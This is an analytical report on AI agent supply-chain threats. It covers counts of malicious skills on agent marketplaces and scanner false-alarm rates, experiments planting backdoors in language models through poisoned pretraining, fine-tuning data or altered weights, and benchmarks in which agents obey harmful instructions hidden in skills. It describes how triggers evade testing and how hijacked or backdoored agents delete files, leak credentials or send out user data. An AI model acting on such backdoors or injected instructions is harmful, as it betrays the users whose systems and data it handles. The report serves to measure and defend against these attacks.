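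Reported rates of prompt injection differ widely, probably because the studies label attacks differently. Guo and colleagues found almost none in the wild, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected it in 91% of their confirmed cases. A written instruction to install a fake helper program can count as malware delivery, because of what it leads to, or as prompt injection, because it is text that misleads an agent. In the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues examined, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the instruction file and 8.5% were in separate program files, so a scanner that reads only code will miss most of them.

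Because the real examples were so alike, Guo and colleagues had a language model write 3,214 more, covering types of attack that are rare in the wild. They kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could verify in a test run. With 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites, the benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills, plus 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that the team treated as harmless. The table gives results for four of the 12 scanner configurations built for skills. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches. The last column applies each scanner's error rate to a marketplace like the one Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, with 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious.

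| Scanner | Recall, full benchmark | Recall, 703 real skills | False alarms in 4,000 | Expected false alarms in 98,380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 | about 36,000 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 | about 15,200 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 | about 2,000 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 | about 100 |

Sentry's scanner, in its language-model mode, had the best overall score, with 98.4% recall and 937 false alarms. In the larger marketplace it would flag about 154 of the 157 malicious skills and some 23,000 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 150 would be correct. When malicious skills are this rare, any scanner that often flags harmless ones can produce a count made up almost entirely of false alarms.

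VirusTotal's position depends heavily on the test set. It recognises the malware that most real malicious skills deliver, but has little to detect when an attack consists only of words. Its four false alarms may also understate how often it flags harmless skills. The harmless skills in the test had passed ClawHub's own screening, and if that screening already used VirusTotal, skills it flagged would have been less likely to be included. Nobody knows whether future attackers will write skills like the invented ones.

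### Industry counts and what a download proves

Security companies have published larger totals with less detail about their methods. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. ESET flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or about one in 300, as malicious. That is twice the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, a fairly small difference for such different analyses.

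Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious tools. The marketplaces were also growing fast, with Skillsmp.com going from about 15,000 skills in December 2025 to 73,000 a month later and more than 1.6 million when Guo and colleagues wrote their paper. The number of malicious skills could therefore rise steeply while the risk from any one skill fell.

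In November 2026 the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, which installed trojans, password stealers and cryptocurrency miners. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, doesn't say how many skills Acronis examined, so the share that were malicious can't be calculated. Some of these skills may well be among the 703 in MalSkillBench or Antiy's 1,184.

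Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of credential-stealing skills that the research team found in the summer of 2026 on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. The family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million, and it was still on the site's trending list on 1 August. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills under similar names, waited until the copies became popular, and then added instructions for the agent to collect cloud passwords, login keys and other secrets and send them to the attackers. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they were told about, but users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

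Zenity's total of 1.7 million counts installations, and Zenity does not claim that it equals the number of victims. Vercel counts each installation separately, so one person who installs a skill on three machines adds three, and Zenity added together the counts for different skills. Several skills in the family each had almost 300,000 installations, which would make sense if people installed the whole set at once. In that case, the total would correspond to about 300,000 sets. Anyone who installed a skill before the attackers changed it received a harmless copy, at least until the next update.

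A download proves only that a server sent out a file, not that an agent opened it, that the harmful step worked, or that a person was involved. If the attack uses a fake prerequisite, the victim also has to install a second program. Attackers can inflate download counts to make a skill look trustworthy, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with large counts before their removal. Still, a high count means that the skill was easy to find and that the marketplace was in effect recommending it, which makes Zenity's finding serious even though the number of victims is unknown.

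### Harmful intent and excessive access

A skill can be dangerous without being malicious. If the accounting firm's invoice skill comes from an honest author but can run any command and send data over the internet, a stranger can still misuse it by planting an instruction in an email.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured each skill's intent and access separately. They took 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used. One language model read each skill and judged its intent and what it could do. The team also ran all but three of the skills in isolation.

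The model classified 206 listings as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4%. At least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading credentials, was present in 4,431 listings (70%). Half could run commands. In 628 listings, the skill combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, which is enough for an attacker to steal data by planting an instruction. The team observed no theft in those cases.

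The study also gave each listing an exposure score based on how far its capabilities reach. Of the 1,621 listings in the top two bands, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a marketplace that removed every skill with hostile intent would still leave four-fifths of its most powerful skills in place. Removing those too would be the wrong remedy, because many need their access. A backup tool, for example, must read files. But users can seldom see what access they are accepting. The format lets authors list tools that the agent may use without asking, and only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header listed any. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill could do. Even an accurate list wouldn't protect users, because it only lets the agent skip confirmation prompts for the listed tools and doesn't block others.

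The study's figures for intent are less solid than its figures for access because they rely on model scores above a threshold. When the team scanned 89 listings again, 84% got the same verdict. Openly published attack tools, which security testers also use, made up about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat. Reviewers were still checking the flagged skills when the paper appeared. They had finished reviewing the unflagged ones, and none of the 140 they read in full was malicious. Statistically, up to about 2.1% of the benign group, or some 125 skills, could still be malicious.

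Pandey and colleagues note that their 5.4% is close to the 5.2% in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, and call this weak evidence that both figures are about right. The evidence is very weak, because both studies relied on language models' judgments and had trouble with security tools, so they may share the same errors.

### Why the counts differ

The table compares the studies that give both a number of malicious skills and a number examined.

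| Source | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News, on Koi's audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Company audit of ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | about 1,600 | 5.2% | High-severity patterns |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Observed behaviour and manual review |
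| Expert Insights, on ESET's analysis | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% | Company analysis |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% | Language model's score |

The reported rates depend most on the standard of proof. The two studies led by Liu covered the same two marketplaces a month apart, but their rates differ by a factor of more than 30. The higher rate includes skills that looked dangerous when read, while the lower rate includes only skills that misbehaved under observation. If Liu, Chen and colleagues had counted all 4,287 of their candidates, they would have reported 4.4%, close to the rates in the other studies based on reading alone.

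Copies can inflate a count. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a malicious skill again whenever somebody republished it under a new name or account, and they found that one party had produced more than 40 skills with the same pattern. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an extreme case from November. The company AIR Security found 487 public repositories carrying the same malicious kit, but 413 of them were forks, which are copies that a GitHub user can make with one click. Twenty others belonged to real developers, whose repositories the attacker had altered with a stolen login token. Depending on the question, this counts as one campaign, 74 repositories without the forks, or 487 with them. The largest number is relevant to someone who might stumble on a copy, but it is almost useless for estimating how many attackers there are.

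How a study treats removed skills can raise or lower the rate of malicious skills it reports. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they note that malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills, and Guo and colleagues searched for deleted skills. Studies of what is online today measure the risk to current users after the marketplace has removed skills, while studies of everything ever published measure what attackers have attempted.

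VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. People often submit a file because it worries them, so the share of malicious skills in such a collection would not apply to a marketplace.

The figures from Liu, Chen and colleagues and from ESET are the most useful for estimating the chance that any given skill on a large index is malicious, and they suggest a few in a thousand. The chance can be 50 times higher on a small marketplace during an attack.

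### Model files and fake repositories

Malicious uploads to model marketplaces come in two main kinds. In the first, the model file itself runs code. Much AI software is written in Python, whose traditional format for saving data, pickle, stores steps for rebuilding the saved object. Those steps can include calls to other programs, so loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code. A newer format, safetensors, removes this danger by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, though some repositories also include Python scripts that the user must agree to run.

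The second kind is a fake repository, in which an attacker offers malware under the name of a model or AI tool. One was discovered on Hugging Face in May 2026. Pogorelec reports that Acronis has also documented malicious payloads on the site disguised as models, datasets and AI applications, but gives no count. Such fakes are easy to overlook because unfamiliar accounts often upload legitimate repackaged copies of famous models.

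Scanners can look for malicious code in model files much as they do in packages, so researchers could in principle measure what share of models contain it. That figure would not count backdoors in model weights.

### Changes after the count

Most of these studies examined each skill once, but a skill can change afterwards. ESET warns that a developer could release a helpful skill, make it malicious for a day and then restore it before anyone noticed. The Zenity family worked partly this way, since a scan of the early copies would have found nothing. A skill can also become harmful without its author changing it. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 listings that depended on other software, and 99% of these had at least one dependency without a fixed version. An attack on a dependency, like the one on LiteLLM, could therefore make a harmless skill harmful the day after it passed every check.

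Repeated scans would catch some of these changes, but they would still miss skills shared privately or inside a company, which the academic studies did not cover. They also would not show how many agents loaded a malicious skill while it was available. Marketplace operators could help estimate that number by publishing, for every skill they remove, when it turned malicious and how many separate accounts installed or updated it after that date.

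## Experiments that plant backdoors in models

Researchers have counted malicious skills, but nobody has done the same for backdoored models. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who planted backdoors in their own models and measured how often the backdoors worked. Several teams have done this with agents, where the hidden behaviour is an action on the user's computer rather than bad text.

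### How a model learns a backdoor, and why tests miss it

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make each next token of the training text more likely. If a certain output regularly follows a certain phrase in that text, the model learns to produce the output after the phrase, much as it learns to continue a French sentence in French. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can therefore teach the model an association that appears nowhere else in the data. The model still learns from the rest of the data, so its ordinary abilities need not suffer.

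In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, largely from the web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on chosen examples of good answers and then rewards answers that people prefer or that solve a task. A backdoor planted earlier can survive post-training if none of the later examples contains the trigger, because nothing in them corrects what the model does when the trigger appears.

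Ordinary evaluation doesn't detect a backdoor because a model with one does as well as a clean model on any test without the trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger phrase, and cleverer search methods have had mixed results.

The trigger can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding models to misbehave only in one harness. The backdoor worked in that harness in 62.8% of trials with a 4-billion-parameter model and 95.0% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The same trigger never worked in a different harness, so a test run there would not have revealed the backdoor.

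Attackers can plant a backdoor from three positions. Someone who posts text online needs no access to the developer, but can't control whether the text gets into the training data or what happens to the model afterwards. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data, such as a contractor, contributes to a much smaller dataset that is used later, though the developer still runs the training. Someone who publishes altered weights controls everything up to the release and can test the backdoor beforehand, but has to get people to download the model.

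### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, then put them through standard safety training. Syros and colleagues explain that in one version the trigger made the model write insecure code. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which helped them look safe in tests.

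The experiment by Hubinger's team is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. But the team had full control of the models when it planted the backdoors, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an outsider could have planted one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a backdoor. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an impractical amount for a large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

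The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

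Producing gibberish is a behaviour that is easy to teach and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the exact number of documents. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

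### A backdoor that survives the making of an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a far more harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole process of building an agent. They examined whether an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data could make the finished agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program at any time without altering the model again.

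The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. It then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This later training used no poisoned data and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The team trained each poisoned model three times with different random starting points.

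The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that already occurs on the target organisation's computers, so the victim's own request supplies it. The other was a rare string that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it, as in a prompt injection. For each kind, the team wrote about 1,000 test requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. The headline figure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The single-try figure is the share of all answers that contained it. The table gives averages over the three runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

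| Model size | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Planted trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Planted trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

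Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who will accept any victim. But the successes were concentrated in a small share of requests, which limits the benefit of repetition. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the planted trigger, 44% of requests would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. On those requests, roughly one try in six worked. An attacker would gain more from the agent meeting the trigger in many different tasks than from many attempts at the same one.

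The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the team removed the trigger from its test requests, and never on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks after post-training.

Hu and colleagues tested the natural trigger with requests to set up software, where fetching and running a script is fairly normal. They tested the planted trigger with unrelated tasks, leaving out any that involved downloading or installing. They don't report a control showing how the poisoned models respond to the same setup requests without the natural trigger. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of task, and it isn't certain how closely the behaviour depends on the natural trigger.

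The poison did not reduce ordinary ability, so a buyer comparing scores would have no reason to prefer the clean model. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. As finished agents, the poisoned models began the command correctly in 67.2% of the standard terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and matched the reference command exactly in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%.

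Testing too early could also miss a backdoor. Just after pretraining, the natural trigger worked on 1.3% of requests in one of the three 4-billion-parameter models and on 85.0% in another. After fine-tuning for conversation, it worked on more than 83% in all three. The two later training stages hardly changed the average. Someone who tested the first model before fine-tuning might have judged it safe, and the developer's own clean training would then have made the backdoor effective.

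These were small, simple agents that answered each request in one step. The team counted a success when the command appeared in the answer, without running it. That matters little, since a language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the natural trigger and 93.7% of those for the planted one would have worked as written. The short post-training is a bigger limitation. A commercial developer would probably use far more than 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, and nobody has tested whether this backdoor would survive that.

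### How much poisoned text the attack needs

Even 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or very roughly 75 million words of English. Syros and colleagues put the full set at 500,000 documents, or about 200 tokens per document on average. That is 2,000 times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but only about 240 times as much text, because the documents Souly and colleagues used were longer.

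Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. The percentages in the table are for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its training, with the planted trigger and 32 tries per request. Those in the last row are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Hidden behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | about 420,000 | Gibberish | Worked at all four sizes |
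| Hu and colleagues | 250 | about 50,000 | Running a command | No success at any of three sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | about 500,000 | Running a command | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 50,000 | about 10 million | Running a command | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 500,000 | about 100 million | Running a command | 10.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, which involve similar amounts of text. An amount that reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish made a finished agent produce a working command on 14 of 1,000 requests, or in about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same requests without the trigger produced no working commands, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak. The lower result with 50,000 documents is probably noise.

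The two papers are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for one simple behaviour hardly changes with the size of the model, but not that the same number is enough for every behaviour. They say that actions by agents still need to be tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

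Hu and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether the number of poisoned documents needed to trigger harmful actions stays constant across model sizes. They gave 50,000 poisoned documents to one model of each size and scaled the amount of clean text to the model. The planted trigger then worked on 0.6% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The 20.8% rate is higher than in any of the three main runs at that size, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. With only one run per size and such large differences between runs, any apparent pattern is unreliable. The team also didn't test the natural trigger on the largest model with any amount between 250 and 500,000 poisoned documents, so it is unclear how few would be enough to keep the success rate near 92.7%.

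Someone may also find a way to plant a backdoor with fewer than 100 million tokens, because the results depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The figures above are for the more effective of two ways of writing them. With the other, the natural trigger worked on only 3.2% of requests at 4 billion parameters, and the planted trigger worked on almost none.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text an attacker posts in web comments would reach a model's training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through an open developer's filters. Software that extracts a page's text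 kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the remaining filters. Together, these figures give a page about a 0.13% chance of carrying an attacker's comment into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting could manage, and about 385 million pages to place 500,000. The real numbers are probably higher, since the estimate ignores websites' own protections against automated comments. Other routes may be more efficient, and an attacker who controlled a popular website or dataset would not need comment sections. Still, the only attack that anyone could plausibly carry out through comments is the one that makes a model produce gibberish, because taking over an agent requires far more text.

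No team has carried out the whole attack on the open web. Souly et al. and Hu et al. added poisoned data directly to their own training sets. Graf et al. simulated posting comments because real ones might have harmed other people's models.

### Whether larger models are easier to backdoor

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attack succeeded more often in larger models with both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the poisoned text, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, and they expect the danger to be at least as great in frontier models.

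The trend is based on three model sizes, the largest less than seven times the smallest. The bigger version of Apertus 1.5, one of the fully open models, has 70 billion parameters, more than 17 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Big models are also trained on much more text. With 10 trillion training tokens, for example, an attacker would have to supply 10 billion poisoned tokens to keep the share at 0.1%. The same 100 million tokens would make up only 0.001%, and no run has tested such a low share in such a large model. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

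Other experiments give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. According to Souly and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference between models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend to *Sleeper Agents* with a milder kind of poison, which made models favour one brand over another. About 40% of the effect remained after clean fine-tuning at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained at 1.3 billion. Hu's and Graf's results could both be right, because Graf's models were mostly smaller and a preference between brands isn't a backdoor.

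The near-constant result is a good reason to doubt that size alone protects a model, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk for a frontier model. For the natural trigger, the 32-try figure is already close to its maximum, so a continuing trend would have to appear in the single-try rate or with the planted trigger. Testing for one would mean training much larger models from scratch. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips, and the team needed several such models.

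### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Someone who supplies fine-tuning data needs far fewer poisoned examples, because the datasets are smaller and closer to the agent's work. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested poisoned versions of demonstrations, the recorded sessions from which an agent learns to browse the web or use tools. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%. The attack also worked when the experimenters tampered only with the environment in which the developer records the demonstrations. A developer who records an agent's sessions on real websites may therefore collect poisoned data even without a dishonest supplier.

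The coding experiments by Syros and colleagues suggest that some such results may overstate how well these attacks work. They started with about 2,400 successful coding sessions and added poisoned ones. When the poisoned sessions numbered up to 10% of the clean ones (about 240), the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data, but never on five outside software projects. At 25%, it worked on the outside projects in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials, depending on the model and the harmful action. At 50%, it worked on them in 84.1% to 94.8%. On familiar tasks, it worked in 85.9% to 100% of trials at both of these higher rates, so testing only on those tasks would have hidden most of the difference between the two rates.

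A contractor could hardly hide 1,200 poisoned sessions in a set of 2,400. These percentages also aren't comparable to Hu and colleagues' 0.1%, which is a share of pretraining tokens. Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the practical side of poisoning a developer's fine-tuning data less than they have studied poisoning the web. It is still unclear how easily a dishonest supplier could get enough poisoned examples past a developer's checks.

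### Altered weights

An attacker who publishes altered weights can easily use a 50% poison rate, because the attacker controls the training data and no one else inspects it. Syros and colleagues studied this kind of attacker. They fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on a single data-centre chip. Both models are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Depending on the version, the hidden behaviour deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands the user typed, or gave the attacker remote access. Unlike Hu and colleagues, the team ran the agents in an isolated environment and counted an attack as successful only if the harm occurred.

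The backdoors worked in coding harnesses the models had not been trained for, though less reliably. With one version of the backdoor, the smaller model's average success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, the harness in its training examples. The rate fell to 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. In nearly every condition, the models never misbehaved without the trigger.

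Fine-tuning on poisoned data made the models worse at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short period of clean reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9% without weakening the backdoor, which reached its highest success rate, 96.2%, at the end. On a second benchmark, the smaller model finished at 35.6%, above the original's 31.0%.

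The team concludes that this extra training recovers most or all of the loss, but this overstates the larger model's recovery. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% after poisoning and 47.3% at the end. It looks nearly recovered only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded, and those runs matter to a user waiting for an answer. The smaller model's gain is measured against an original that had no extra training, and an honest developer's extra training might have improved it just as much. An attentive user could have noticed that the larger model had become slower and less successful, but would have had no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

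In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested a harm that is harder to notice and closer to the accounting firm's situation. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, on 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger. The triggers were combinations of ordinary words from a particular profession, so users would set them off during their normal work. The agent then made one tool call to look up what it had stored about the user and another to send it to an outside server, while still answering the question helpfully. In a test environment with invented personal data, the models made both calls in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases. Their scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by about 0.9%.

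An evaluator who read only the answers would find almost nothing wrong, but the tool calls are easier to catch. With one-word triggers, the models also made the suspicious calls on 40 to 60 of 5,000 general questions unrelated to the chosen profession (0.8% to 1.2%), so someone who logged every outgoing request during testing might have discovered the behaviour by accident. Longer triggers reduced the rate to about 0.1%, or about five calls.

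The evidence is strongest for attackers who publish altered weights. These experiments used models that people run, and the training didn't depend on a developer's cooperation or on a web crawl happening to collect the attacker's data. The experiments don't show whether users would download the altered models. A stranger's improved version of a famous model has to compete for attention, but Longpre and colleagues found that one repackager's uploads had the largest share of downloads, so users do accept models from intermediaries. If the accounting firm got its model this way, its safety depends on the intermediary as well as the original developer.

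Users and intermediaries often fine-tune a downloaded model again. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it in place or redirect it. A firm that adapts a model to its own invoices may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it can't count on doing so.

### Backdoors in released models

No one appears to have publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model carries a deliberate backdoor. Researchers planted all the backdoors described above, and the earlier work that Syros and colleagues review is also experimental. Syros and colleagues kept their altered models off public sites, and Zhang and Pei did not release theirs.

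To show that a model had been deliberately backdoored, an investigator would have to find a trigger that reliably produces the harmful behaviour, then show that somebody put it there on purpose, since models also pick up odd associations from ordinary text. One strange answer, or suspicion of the developer or its government, would not be enough. Outsiders could search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 for the examples responsible. Most open-weight models are released without their training data, so only the developer could search it, and a developer who had planted the backdoor would not want to help.

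Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors either.

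## Experiments on hijacked agents and on spread between agents

Even if an agent's model is sound, an attacker can hijack the agent by tampering with its instructions. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how often agents obey harmful instructions hidden in skills. Other experiments let agents interact to test whether a planted instruction would spread between them.

### Harmful instructions in skills

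In *Skill-Inject* (2026), Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hid harmful instructions in 23 otherwise useful skills, then gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its own company's coding harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). The benchmark has 202 pairings of a task with a planted instruction. In 76 of them, the instruction is one that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. In the other 126, whether the instruction is harmful depends on the circumstances. Uploading every edited presentation to a backup server, for example, is sensible if the server belongs to the user's company but theft if it belongs to an attacker.

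Many agents followed even the plainly harmful instructions. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded in a single attempt, and how often at least one of five attempts succeeded when the researchers moved the instruction to different places in the skill file. The two columns use different sets of attacks and different judges, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much repeated attempts raise the success rate.

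| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Stronger models were not reliably safer. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the most resistant, and GPT-5.2 obeyed less than half as often as its coding-specialised version.

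When the harm depended on the circumstances and the agent had no guidance, it followed the planted instruction in 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. Not all of these are clear failures, since an agent that knows nothing about a server can't tell whose it is. The team therefore repeated the tests with a security policy in the system prompt that either prohibited or authorised the planted action.

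Averaged over three models, the prohibition reduced the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, so agents still did something they had been told not to do in about a quarter of cases. With the authorisation, the rate was 43.1%, slightly lower than with no policy, even though following the instruction was now correct. Some models apparently became more cautious at any mention of security, whatever the policy allowed. The test also favoured the defenders, because the researchers wrote each policy to fit the planted instruction. The accounting firm would have to write its policy without knowing what a malicious skill might ask for.

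Attackers did better when they controlled more of the skill. Adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent loads at startup, raised the attack success rate under the prohibition from 26.1% to 43.7%, nearly cancelling the prohibition's benefit. Among attacks whose harm depended on the circumstances, those that hid the harmful step in a script succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for written instructions, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

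Schmotz and colleagues used simple attacks and did not tailor them to a particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But the rates they report apply only after an agent has loaded a malicious skill, and such skills are rare on the large marketplaces.

### The effect of the harness

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub. The team made the other 81 by adding attacks, usually disguised as a routine part of the job, to popular harmless skills. The tests used fake credentials and dummy servers. Every model ran with a minimal set of tools, and some also ran in a full harness. The table shows the results for the 91 malicious tasks.

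| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | Agent refused | No sign of the attack | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
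| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |

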